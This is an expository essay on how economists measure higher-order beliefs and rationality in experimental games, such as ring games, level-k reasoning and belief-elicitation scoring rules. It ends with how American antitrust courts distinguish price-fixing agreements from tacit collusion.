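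Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, tried to improve people's understanding of a game without changing their beliefs about opponents. In the game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 tokens and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one token less than the opponent gets a bonus of at least 20. If both ask for the same number, each gets 10 extra. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on.

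Some participants then received a lesson in game theory that explained this reasoning but not what people usually choose. They played again, against people who had not had the lesson. Someone who had asked for 18 because she expected her opponent to ask for 19 still had the same reason to, so a change in her choice would suggest that she had not previously understood the game well enough to reason further.

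Alaoui and Penta found that ability limited a large share of people when they faced opponents they considered more sophisticated. But the lesson may also have changed some people's beliefs, because once reasoning has become obvious to someone, they may assume it is obvious to everyone else.

In another part of the study, Alaoui and Penta raised Ann's stakes and had her play against a choice Bob had already made in a low-stakes game with somebody else. Bob could not have been responding to her higher stakes, so any change in her choice had to come from her own greater effort. By comparing this with games in which both players' stakes rose, they found that a significant share of people also consider how much incentive their opponent has to think, so a person's level is not fixed even within one game.

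### Opponents who are certain to be rational

If doubts about other people limit how many levels players reason through, they should reason through more levels against reliable computers. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2024) told participants that their opponents were computers that aimed to earn as much as possible, believed that everyone else would do the same, and believed that everyone else believed this of the computers. In a second condition, the same participants played against choices that other people had made. The study analysed the choices of 293 students, who played both ring games and guessing games.

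In the ring-game roles without an obvious best choice, the share of people who chose the equilibrium option was 10 to 15 percentage points higher against computers than against people. 85% of participants reached at least as high an order against computers as against people, so doubts about other people's reasoning had apparently limited some of them. But even against computers, about 70% failed to reach an order of 3 in both kinds of game. Unless they disbelieved or misunderstood the instructions, their own ability limited them. Chen, Fong and Lin acknowledge that the instructions could also have caused the improvement by hinting at how to reason.

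Ann may also have no doubt that Bob is rational but still be unable to tell what he will do. One participant in an experiment reported in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2021) complained that "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum". Participants played two games and then put a value on each. A player who could predict a rational opponent could expect to earn more in one game than in the other. In the less valuable game, the opponent had a choice that was always best, so predicting it was easy. A player who preferred this game revealed that she couldn't predict her opponent in the other.

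Among participants who believed that their opponents were rational, 64% behaved this way. The figures come from a partly preliminary draft. About 70% of participants reasoned the same way whether their opponent was an undergraduate or a doctoral student in economics. Most of the rest could predict only one of the two, more often the doctoral student. Neither Kneeland's orders nor the level-k model describes these people, because both assume that a player who stops reasoning has some definite expectation about the others.

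### How the game affects the count

An order of rationality would be more useful to an observer if it stayed the same across situations. Cerigioni and colleagues had 229 engineering students in Madrid play ring games, guessing games, two-player games with four options each, and a new kind called e-ring games. They found no evidence that individual students had a consistent order across the games. As Chen, Fong and Lin report, the correlation between the orders found in ring games and in guessing games was only 0.10.

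Chen, Fong and Lin found that people were slightly more consistent when they played against computers. About 38% had the same order in ring games and guessing games, roughly 6 percentage points more than expected by chance. Against human choices, the match was no better than chance. Beliefs about opponents may therefore explain part of the inconsistency, but most people's order differed between the games even against computers.

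The ring game may also encourage people to reason further than they normally would. Each player depends on only one other, so looking for the next relevant table leads a participant from Ann to Bob, then to Carol and Dan. Cerigioni and colleagues designed the e-ring game to avoid this. Its two players receive automatic messages, as in the electronic mail game, and their payoffs depend on how many they receive.

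In the version that tests four orders, each player receives one or two messages, and the second player receives either the same number as the first or one more. After two messages, the first player has a choice that is always best, so the second player can work out what to do after two messages. The first player can then work out what to do after one message, and finally the second player can do the same. But a first player with one message has to consider that the second may have one or two, so the reasoning doesn't follow a single path from table to table.

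Cerigioni and colleagues identified 36 students who had shown no more than first-order rationality in the guessing games and two-player games. Of these, 17% (six students) appeared to have fourth-order rationality in the ring games, but none did in the e-ring games. Six is a small number, but the result is what one would expect if the ring's layout had led them through the reasoning. The students' ranking in the e-ring games was also the most closely related to their university entrance exam scores.

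The simpler games can also overstate how deeply people reason. In the guessing game with two-thirds of the average, 19% of all the students seemed to have higher-order beliefs that they showed in neither kind of ring game. A student can guess 22 for several reasons, while ring and e-ring games test every step up to a high order. Kneeland's 22% therefore describes people playing anonymous ring games, and an observer has no good reason to apply it to bakers in a market or runners in a park.

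### Separating depth from beliefs about depth

The question is hard partly because "level 2" can describe either a player who can take only two steps of reasoning or one who believes that others take at most one. In *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, Liu and Ziegler (2025) propose a framework with a separate number for each. A player's *level* determines what she believes about the levels of others, and her *depth* is the number of steps she carries out. They assume that everyone can reason without limit, so any limit on a player's behaviour comes from her beliefs.

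Thinking more than two steps ahead provably does not change a level-2 player's choice, because she believes that everyone else is at a lower level. But if a player's depth, the number of steps she can complete, is lower than her level, the standard model predicts much less. Consider a guessing game for two, where each player aims at two-thirds of the other's number. A level-3 player who completes all three steps guesses 15, but if she completes only two, the model predicts only that her guess will be at most 44.

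Liu and Ziegler then make weaker assumptions about beliefs. Each player believes only that her opponent is at some lower level, which could be level 0, and the experimenter doesn't know how people expect a level-0 player to behave. They prove that any choice that is best against some belief can come from a player at any level. For example, a guess of 22 is best for a player who believes that her opponent is at level 0 and will choose 33, whether she is at level 1 or level 10.

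They describe this as essentially "an impossibility result for experimentalists". Experimenters can still infer levels if they assume, for instance, that level-0 players choose at random and that everyone thinks the others are exactly one level below. But the levels they find then depend on those assumptions. A level-2 player who thinks the others are all at level 1 guesses 22, while a level-2 player who thinks half of them choose at random and half are at level 1 expects an average of about 42 and guesses 28.

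### What an ideal experiment could distinguish

Suppose an observer can design any game, and the players reason perfectly and have common belief in each other's rationality. Two people have the same beliefs about whether there is a stag in the forest, and the same beliefs about their partner's beliefs, but differ at the fifth level. Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris showed that some game can separate them. In that game, at least one choice is *rationalizable* (a best reply to some belief compatible with common belief in rationality) for one person but not for the other.

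One way to build such a game is to have the players bet on whether there is a stag, then on each other's bets, then on each other's bets about bets, and so on. A difference in beliefs at the fifth level affects the fifth bet. If two people's beliefs are the same at every level, they have the same rationalizable choices in every game, so the observer cannot tell from their choices how they came by those beliefs.

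These results require the observer to know how much the players value their winnings. If someone prefers a bet that pays when it rains, she may think rain is likely, or she may want the money more on a wet day because she will need a taxi. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Satoru Takahashi analysed the case where the observer can't separate such motives. They showed that two people must choose differently in some game exactly when their preferences differ at some level, where the higher levels are preferences that depend on other people's preferences, and so on. Two people with different beliefs may therefore behave alike in every game, with differences in what they value cancelling out differences in their beliefs.

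A theorem by Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz shows how much can depend on levels that an experimenter would never reach. In the stag hunt, both the stag and the hare are rationalizable. Suppose Ann is certain that the payoffs are the usual ones, certain that Bob is certain of this, and so on for 999 levels. At the thousandth level there is a suspicion that one of them is so hungry that he would take a hare whatever the other did. The consequences work backwards:

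1. The hungry hunter takes a hare.
2. A hunter who thinks his partner is that hungry also takes a hare, because he expects to wait for the stag alone.
3. A hunter who thinks his partner thinks this takes a hare for the same reason.
4. Continuing in this way eventually reaches Ann, whose only rationalizable choice is the hare.

If the suspicion were instead about a hunter who would wait for the stag no matter what, the same steps would leave Ann with only the stag. Her beliefs at the first 999 levels would be the same in both cases. Weinstein and Yildiz proved a similar result for any finite game in which each choice would always be best under some payoffs that the players can conceive of. A tiny change in beliefs at the low levels, together with a suitable change at the high ones, can make any rationalizable choice the only rationalizable one. An observer who had measured any finite number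 of levels, even very accurately, could therefore not use them to rule out a choice that was rationalizable to begin with.

The theorem depends on players who follow the reasoning through every level. Few of Kneeland's participants reasoned beyond the third order, even in a game that laid out the steps for them, so a suspicion at the thousandth level would probably have no effect on real hunters. For them, the levels an experimenter can measure may be the only ones that matter. The theorem is a greater problem for explanations of behaviour that assume ideal players, because those explanations may depend on beliefs that no finite measurement could reach.

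### Why choices can refute common belief but not verify it

One choice can show that people lack common belief in rationality. If Carol chooses A in both ring games, she cannot be both rational and certain that Dan is rational, because she would then have chosen B in the second. To conclude this, the observer has to assume that Carol meant to choose A and cared only about her own earnings. In Friedenberg and Kneeland's experiment, 27 of the 295 participants chose an option that was worse than another option whatever the other players did. On the same assumptions, those 27 were not rational.

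No finite set of choices could show that Carol *has* common belief in rationality. A finite game has only so many options to eliminate, so the elimination ends after some number of rounds, which is four in the four-player ring. A player with an order of 4 then has the same choices left as a player with common belief in rationality, so the game cannot separate them. Adding a fifth player could separate an order of 4 from an order of 5, but not an order of 5 from common belief. Any finite collection of games has the same limit, since one of them has the longest elimination. Therefore at most 22% of Kneeland's participants, the share who reached the top order, could have had common belief in rationality, as the blog post about her paper points out.

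Choices don't prove that people hold even the lower orders of belief, because weaker beliefs could lead to the same choices. For example, B is Carol's best choice in the second game whenever she is more than 87.5% sure that Dan will choose C, yet an experimenter who sees her choose A and then B will treat her as certain that Dan is rational. Different payoffs could raise this threshold to 99% or higher, but no finite payoffs would raise it to 100%.

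## Can people report what they believe others believe?

An observer who can't work out people's beliefs from their choices can ask what they believe. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, use an example from the economist Charles Manski to show why this helps. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A proposer who offers half may be fair-minded, or may be greedy but convinced that the other player will refuse anything less. Both proposers make the same offer, but asking about their beliefs can help tell them apart.

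### Paying for an honest answer

Suppose Ann is about to play a stag hunt with Bob, and an experimenter wants to know how likely she thinks he is to wait for the stag. Paying her $10 times the probability she gave to whatever he does would reward exaggeration. If she thinks the chance is 80%, she would earn $6.80 on average by saying so and $8 by saying 100%.

The most common solution is the *quadratic scoring rule*, introduced in 1950 to encourage weather forecasters to give honest opinions. If Ann reports a probability *r* that Bob will wait, she gets $10 × (1 − (1 − *r*)²) if he waits and $10 × (1 − *r*²) if he leaves.

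| Ann reports | Payment if Bob waits | Payment if Bob leaves | Average if she believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $8.30 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $8.30 |
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $8.00 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

If Ann believes *p* and reports *r*, she loses $10 × (*p* − *r*)² on average compared with an honest report. Honesty is therefore best on average, but a small distortion costs little. A report that differs from her belief by 10 percentage points costs her 10 cents on average.

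Someone who dislikes risk may also report 50% to guarantee $7.50, rather than take a gamble worth $8.40 on average. The *binarized scoring rule* avoids this by rewarding accuracy with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize instead of more money. A report of 80% then earns a 96% chance of the prize if Bob waits and a 36% chance if he leaves. Anyone who wants the prize should maximise their overall chance of winning it, however they feel about risk.

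Experiments give mixed evidence on how much the choice of payment rule matters in practice. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment in which Thomas Palfrey and Stephanie Wang asked observers to predict the next moves in other people's games. Observers whose payment rule rewarded exaggeration gave more extreme probabilities and made worse forecasts than those whose rule rewarded honesty. But in another experiment, people who received a flat fee were as accurate as people paid by the quadratic rule.

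### Scoring a belief about a belief

Experimenters can check Ann's prediction of Bob's action against what he does. Her prediction of his belief is harder to check, so they ask Bob what he believes and score her guess against his answer.

Manski and Neri (2013), in *First- and Second-order Subjective Expectations in Strategic Decision-Making*, measured beliefs about another player's beliefs in a game of hide-and-seek. One player hid $10 in box A or box B, and the other tried to find it. As Schotter and Trevino explain, the seeker stated the probability that the money was in box A. The hider then gave the probability that the seeker's answer fell into each of six ranges: 0–5%, 5–20%, 20–50%, 50–80%, 80–95% and 95–100%.

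Suppose a hider gives a probability of 20% to the range 20–50%, 60% to 50–80% and 20% to 80–95%. If the seeker said 70%, the hider was off by 0.4 on the correct range and by 0.2 on each of the two wrong ones. The squares of these errors add up to 0.24. The quadratic rule, on the same scale as in Ann's table, subtracts half of this sum from 1 and pays $10 × (1 − 0.12) = $8.80. If the seeker had said 30%, the squares would have added up to 1.04, and the hider would have received $4.80.

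This method pays the hider for predicting what the seeker *reports*. If cautious seekers say 70% when they believe 90%, a hider who understands them perfectly should predict 70%. Any distortion in seekers' reports of their own beliefs therefore carries over into hiders' reports of what seekers believe.

Each further level of belief is also harder to report. A first-order belief about two boxes is one number, and a second-order belief in this experiment is a list of six numbers. A third-order belief would have to give a probability to every list the other player might have written, and there would be 3,003 possible lists even if players could use only multiples of 10%.

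Experimenters can simplify the task by asking only for a best guess and the probability that it is right, but they then learn little about the other possibilities a person considered. They can also set up a chain in which Ann estimates a quantity, Bob earns more the closer he comes to Ann's estimate, and Carol earns more the closer she comes to Bob's. Carol's answer is a third-order belief, but still a single number. If all three have seen the same evidence, Carol can do well by giving her own estimate of the quantity without thinking about Bob or Ann, so her answer may not show what she believes about their beliefs.

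### How many levels people can follow

Paying people can't improve their answers if they lose track of the question. Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998), in *Theory-of-mind deficits and causal attributions*, read students short stories and asked who thought what about whom. The students did fairly well on questions with up to four levels of nested thoughts but made far more mistakes at the fifth. They made few mistakes on equally long questions about the order of events, so poor memory for the stories doesn't explain the result.

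O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) put the limit higher in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*. Their participants could still follow seven levels, and tended to find this easier when they watched actors perform a scene than when a narrator stated the characters' thoughts. A person may therefore understand a situation that she could not describe if asked, "What do you believe Bob believes you believe?" In both experiments, however, the story supplied the beliefs, whereas people in a game would have to work them out.

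### When people act against their stated beliefs

If people report their beliefs honestly and play sensibly, their choices should be the best replies to what they say they expect others to do. In two-choice games, where random choice would give 50%, choices were best replies 75% of the time in an experiment by Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter and 89% in Manski and Neri's. In experiments with three choices, the rates were between 63% and 69%, compared with 33% for random choice. Schotter and Trevino conclude from such results that stated beliefs are meaningful.

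The strongest evidence against people's ability to report what they believe about others comes from an experiment Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker published in 2008. Participants played 14 three-choice games once each, without learning the results, and also stated what they believed their opponents would do. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker treated each report as another noisy choice, in which a person picks whichever report seems likely to pay best. This let them estimate the beliefs behind people's moves separately from those behind their reports. In most of the games, the two sets of beliefs differed by more than chance could explain. People may think harder about an opponent's payoffs when asked what the opponent will do.

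Some mismatches between people's stated beliefs and their moves are deliberate. Kyle Hyndman and colleagues had pairs play the same game for 20 rounds. Pairs settled on the equilibrium only when one player kept choosing the equilibrium move before it was the best reply to his stated beliefs. He gave up money to teach his partner what to expect. An observer who compared only his current belief with his current move would have called him irrational.

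Researchers can also check second-order reports against first-order ones. If a hider thinks the seeker is probably convinced the money is in box A, he should also expect the seeker to look there. Manski and Neri tested whether people's two sets of beliefs ranked the possibilities in the same order, and whether they matched in the probabilities they assigned. They found that participants differed in how coherent their beliefs were, so a high rate of best replies to first-order beliefs does not show second-order reports are equally reliable.

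### How asking changes play

A person who has been coordinating by habit may start thinking about what her partner will do only because an experimenter asks. Her answer could be honest and match her next move, but it would not show that she had the belief before she was asked.

Elisabet Rutström and Nathaniel Wilcox tested for such effects in a repeated game with very uneven payoffs. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

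| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 19, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Some participants stated probabilities in every round and earned money for accuracy under the quadratic rule. A second, unpaid group just said which move they expected, and a third group answered no questions. Row players who earned money for their predictions played differently from those who answered no questions, but unpaid predictions made little difference. The column players, whose payoffs were more even, played the same way in all three groups.

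According to Rutström and Wilcox, players who answered no questions took perhaps twenty rounds to develop beliefs as accurate as those that paid players had from the start. Schotter and Trevino argue that asking may therefore be harmless, because it only speeds up learning. Their argument is more reassuring to an economist studying how experienced players behave than to an observer trying to learn what a group believed the first time it acted together.

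Asking people for their beliefs about others does not always affect their behaviour in the same way. In three experiments on contributing to a common fund, asking lowered contributions in one, raised them in another and made no significant difference in the third. The experiments also differed in their payoffs and in how participants were asked for their beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking had no effect on play in their 14 games.

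Another problem is that people may hedge when they are paid for both their choices and their predictions. Someone in a coordination game can choose A and predict that her partner will choose B, so that she earns something whichever option the partner picks. Mariana Blanco and colleagues found that 32.5% of participants hedged like this in a coordination game that paid for both, compared with 15.4% when only one of the two counted towards payment. Many experimenters therefore pay for only one task, chosen at random.

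### When the payment rule distorts the answer

Researchers usually can't tell whether a stated belief is honest, because only the person stating it knows the true one. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by asking a question with a known answer. They told students the probability that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 2 in 10, and then asked how likely it was that the red urn had been selected. Students could win $8 under the binarized scoring rule, and the researchers told all of them that an honest answer would give them the best chance of winning.

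The groups differed in what else they saw. The table shows how often students gave a probability other than the one on their screen.

| What students saw | All questions | True probability 50% | Other probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |

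Students who knew exactly how the rule rewarded honesty were about twice as likely to give a false answer as those who had to take it on trust. Confusion about the question can't explain this difference, since the question was the same for everyone. On questions where the true probability wasn't 50%, most false answers from students who saw the chances but had no calculator lay between the true probability and 50%.

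In Ann's table, moving her report from 80% to 70% lowers her chance of winning from 96% to 91% in the likely case and raises it from 36% to 51% in the unlikely one. This slightly lowers her overall chance, but it is tempting because she gains 15 points in one case and loses only 5 in the other. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up.

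Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women of winning a contest, which helped explain why more men entered it. The same gap in confidence appeared when participants did not see the figures, but when they did, the gap disappeared and confidence no longer helped explain who entered. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews tests of other methods and concludes that the incentives in the most popular ones discourage honest reports.

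This could also explain some mismatches between beliefs and play. Suppose waiting for the stag is worthwhile only if Bob is at least 70% likely to wait. If Ann thinks the chance is 80% but reports 60%, and then waits, she will seem to be acting against her beliefs when she is actually acting on them and has only misreported them.

### Measuring payoffs, beliefs and rationality together

A mismatch may also arise because the experimenter is wrong about what people want. *Epistemic Experiments* (Healy, 2024) therefore measured how much people valued each outcome as well as what they believed. For example, it asked people what chance of both players getting $20 would be as good as getting $5 themselves while their partner got $10. The answer reflects both how a person feels about risk and how much they care about their partner's earnings.

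Healy also asked people for the probability that their partner would make each move, their best guess at the partner's corresponding belief about them, and the probability that the partner was rational. For the last question, he taught them to calculate expected values and asked whether the partner's move would be "consistent" with the values and beliefs the partner had reported.

The question about rationality had to be separate because answers about a player's moves and beliefs don't show which move is expected under each belief. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to make either of two moves and equally likely to hold either of two beliefs. The first move is sensible only under the first belief, and the second only under the second. Ann would give the same answers about his moves and beliefs whether she was certain that he would make the move that fits his belief, which is rational,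 or certain that he would make the other one, which isn't.

In one experiment, 150 students played five games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns $10 if both cooperate and $5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $15 and the cooperator $1. Of the 45 cooperators with usable answers, 24 made the best choice for themselves given their reported values and beliefs. Of the other 21, 18 had reported values that made defecting at least as good whatever their partner did. Healy thinks many of them valued cooperating for its own sake. His questions could not detect this because they covered amounts of money but not how the players came to earn them.

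Another of the games was a coordination game in which each player preferred a different equilibrium:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | $15, $5 | $2, $1 |
| **Down** | $1, $2 | $5, $10 |

Among the column players who cared mainly about their own earnings, 53 reported beliefs that made Left their best choice. At least half of these players were 90% sure or more that the row player would choose Up. Yet 27 of the 53 chose Right, apparently holding out for the outcome they preferred. When other students played the game in turn and saw that the row player had chosen Up, 26 of 28 chose Left. People may therefore fail to coordinate even when they have a good idea of what their partner will do.

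But of the eight games Healy checked, this was also the only one in which asking the questions clearly changed how people played. With the questions, 93% of row players chose Up, compared with 63% without them. The questions may have caused some of the stubbornness.

Measuring values can also show that behaviour that looks foolish is sensible. In Healy's centipede games, two players took turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass, for up to six moves. If players care only about money and reason backwards from the last move, the first player should stop at once. In a version where passing risked $1 for a chance to gain $5, no pair stopped in the first three moves of the final round. An observer who knew only the payoffs might conclude that the players couldn't reason backwards or that they doubted each other's rationality.

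The reported values suggest a different explanation. In 44% of the positions Healy examined, the player whose turn it was preferred to pass no matter what happened next, because passing cost little and helped the partner a lot. Selfish players could therefore expect some partners to pass. When Healy changed the payoffs so that whoever stopped took almost everything, few players still preferred to pass, and 68% of first movers stopped immediately in the final round.

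### Strategies and beliefs in a repeated game

Stated beliefs can also help separate levels of reasoning that choices alone don't distinguish. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, studied 394 students who played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Before each game, students chose one of ten plans, such as always defecting or copying the partner's previous move. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each plan.

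One student might always defect because she thinks others pick their plans at random, which makes her a level-1 player. Another might do so because she expects everyone else to defect, which can make her a level-2 player. The two make the same moves but state different beliefs. A student who thought others would follow one of two particular plans, each equally likely, might fit neither level, even if she also always defected.

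Gill and Rosokha counted students as fitting a level if neither their plan nor their stated beliefs would cost them more than about 12% of the best possible payoff:

| Fits | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even when classified by their beliefs as well as their plans, about two-thirds of students in the first game did not fit exactly one level. Gill and Rosokha also chose the margin of error that put the most students in the two single-level groups. Their other results depend less on this choice. With different margins, students who scored higher on a reasoning test were still more likely to be at level 2, as were students in the last game.

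The students reported only what they expected others to do, not what they thought others believed, and Gill and Rosokha inferred the reasoning behind those expectations. By the last game, a student who expected others to defect may have worked out that defecting was the others' best reply, or may have just remembered the previous 24 games.

### When a group misreads itself

Members of a real group also have to infer each other's beliefs from behaviour, and the whole group can get them wrong. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members privately hold one view but think most others hold the opposite. Because they act on what they think the others believe, each member's behaviour helps mislead the rest.

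Few women in Saudi Arabia worked outside the home, and by custom husbands usually had the final say, so a man could easily conclude that other husbands objected. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, asked each for his own opinion anonymously, and paid for accurate guesses about the opinions of the others in the room. These guesses were second-order beliefs, which the researchers could check against the anonymous answers. The great majority of the men thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed.

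The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between an online gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Because the researchers chose at random whom to tell, this difference is evidence that the men's beliefs about each other affected what they did.

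Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of men who had heard the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. More of the first group had also been to an interview. Only slightly more of them had a job outside the home, and that difference could have been due to chance.

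## Telling agreement from parallel conduct in price-fixing cases

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. A company acting alone can usually charge as much as it likes, but executives who agree on a price with a competitor may go to prison. When rivals raise prices in the same week and nobody has found a memo or an informer, a court has to work out from their conduct whether they agreed.

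Competitors can charge the same price without agreeing to, so matching prices alone don't prove price-fixing. If crude oil becomes more expensive, every petrol station's costs go up, and their prices may rise together. One company may raise its price openly and wait to see whether the others follow, which economists call price leadership. Sellers who can see each other's prices may also keep them high because each expects the others to respond to a price cut.

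Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns $3,400 a week when both charge a high price and $2,200 when both charge a competitive one. A station that cuts its price alone earns $4,100 that week by taking the other's customers. The other station then cuts its price too, and both earn $2,200 a week from then on. Let δ be the value today, in dollars, that an owner places on a dollar earned next week.

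- Keeping the price high is worth 3,400/(1 − δ).
- Cutting it is worth 4,100 + 2,200δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the price high is better than cutting it whenever δ is above 700/1,900, or about 0.37. If δ is 0.95, keeping the price high is worth $68,000 and cutting it is worth $45,900. Even a one-week price war would deter an owner whose δ is above 0.58, because the cut gains $700 now and loses $1,200 next week.

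Economists call this *tacit collusion*. The owners don't need to speak, because each only has to expect the other to respond to a price cut. But if both already charge the competitive price, neither has a reason to raise it alone, so the calculation doesn't explain how they reached the high price. They may have followed a price leader or secretly agreed to raise prices.

### Where American courts draw the line

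In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose restrictions on the cheaper cinemas that showed films after their first run. Each letter named all eight as addressees, so every distributor could see that its rivals had received the same proposal and that they could see this too. This made the letter close to a public event. The distributors went along with the proposal, though there was no direct evidence that they had discussed it. The Supreme Court accepted that they had agreed among themselves, but added that such an agreement wasn't essential. As Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011) explain in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, it was enough that the distributors joined the scheme "knowing that concerted action was contemplated or invited".

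In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), the Court ruled that "conscious parallelism", in which firms knowingly act alike, is not enough to prove a conspiracy. Film distributors had all refused to supply first-run films to a suburban cinema in Baltimore, but each could give a business reason for preferring the cinemas downtown. The distributors in both cases may have known what their rivals were doing, but only those in *Interstate Circuit* had received a plan they could join.

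Later rulings made agreement harder to prove. In *Matsushita* (1986), American manufacturers accused Japanese electronics companies of conspiring to sell below cost until their American rivals failed. The Court held that conduct as consistent with lawful competition as with conspiracy cannot by itself support a finding of conspiracy. To get to trial, plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. The Court worried that mistaken findings would discourage companies from offering low prices. Kovacic and colleagues point out that this worry has less force when companies are accused of raising prices.

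*Twombly* (2007) extended this scrutiny to the start of a lawsuit. Regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories, and customers alleged that the companies had agreed to do so. The Court required a complaint to contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and said that parallel conduct plus a bare claim of conspiracy is not enough. Plaintiffs therefore need good circumstantial evidence before they can demand the other side's documents, where direct evidence would usually be.

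Some price-fixing cases still end at the pleading stage. Law360's *Concrete Giants Duck Price-Fixing MDL Again, For Good* reports that a federal judge in New York permanently dismissed claims against the world's three dominant producers of concrete admixtures because the buyers had not adequately alleged a conspiracy, or even that the producers had synchronised their price increases in the United States.

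### Ranking the plus factors

Courts call the additional evidence *plus factors*. According to Kovacic and colleagues, the main ones are conduct that would be against each firm's interest without a collective plan, conduct that makes sense only as joint action, regular opportunities to communicate, unusually high profits, and the lack of a believable business reason for what the firms did.

The petrol stations show why courts have to apply this list carefully. An owner who passes up an extra $700 this week is protecting next week's profits, even though he seems to be acting against his own interest. Conduct is good evidence of agreement only if it is against a firm's interest even after taking its rivals' reactions into account.

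Kovacic and colleagues complain that courts rarely say which plus factors matter most. They propose ranking the factors with probability theory, and call those that strongly indicate explicit collusion "super plus factors". Explicit collusion means an agreement that relies on communication, payments between the firms, or both. The method is the Bayesian comparison of explanations described earlier, which weighs evidence by how much more likely it is with an agreement than without one. The percentages in this table are invented to show how the method works, with one suspicious industry in ten assumed to have an agreement.

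| Evidence | Likelihood with an agreement | Likelihood without one | Ratio | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals raise prices together | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Their executives meet regularly | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Prices rise but costs do not | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Each firm also keeps the same customers year after year, although they invite new bids | 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% |

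The last row resembles a 1998 case in which Alabama towns sued their chemical suppliers. The appeals court accepted that price leadership could explain high and rising prices even when costs were stable. But it thought the suppliers had almost no chance of keeping the same distribution of contracts every year without communicating. Towns that invite bids can be expected to respond to a price rise by switching suppliers, so contracts should change hands. Kovacic and colleagues argue that courts often rely on such assumptions about buyers without stating them.

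None of the first three kinds of evidence in the table raises the probability of agreement above 25% on its own, but together they raise it to 50% if they are independent. *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) criticises federal courts for examining circumstantial evidence one piece at a time, although the Supreme Court told juries in 1962 to consider the evidence as a whole. But multiplying the ratios can exaggerate the case if the kinds of evidence share a cause. In an industry with only three firms, for example, executives may keep meeting and prices may keep moving together because there are so few firms.

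### Whether a tacit understanding is an agreement

Lawyers also disagree about whether the petrol station owners should be liable even if they never spoke to each other. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that they should not. An owner who considers how his rival will react is doing what any sensible business does, and a judge could hardly order him to stop without either telling him to ignore an obvious fact about his market or deciding what petrol should cost.

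Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who collude tacitly could choose to compete instead. One seller in effect makes an offer by keeping its price high, and the others accept by doing the same. Punishment, he argued, would make tacit collusion less attractive, as it does for any other cartel. Posner later became a judge, and in 2015 he ruled in favour of phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages. He wrote that tacit collusion was not illegal, partly because a seller who had to avoid it would not know what price to charge, which is close to Turner's objection.

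In 2013, Louis Kaplow revived the case for holding sellers liable for coordinated high prices even if they never communicated. He argued that buyers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers talked. He also argued that a rule requiring communication applies mainly to industries where coordination is hard enough that sellers need to talk, and misses those where coordination is easiest. But his approach would require courts to distinguish coordinated high prices from prices that are high for other reasons, such as customers' loyalty to a brand.

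The disagreement is partly about what a shared plan is. Each owner's expectations support the other's, but on Gilbert's account they have no joint commitment, and neither is entitled to rebuke the other for cutting prices. For Turner, they are two people making separate decisions. Kaplow thinks the distinction has little to do with the harm the law is meant to prevent.

### Sellers who can talk and sellers who can't

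Experimenters can find out what communication adds because they know which sellers talked. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) compared laboratory markets that had different numbers of sellers, with and without a chance to communicate. Talking raised profits in markets of every size, but the gain was largest in medium-sized ones. Sellers who had talked also continued to collude successfully after they could no longer communicate.

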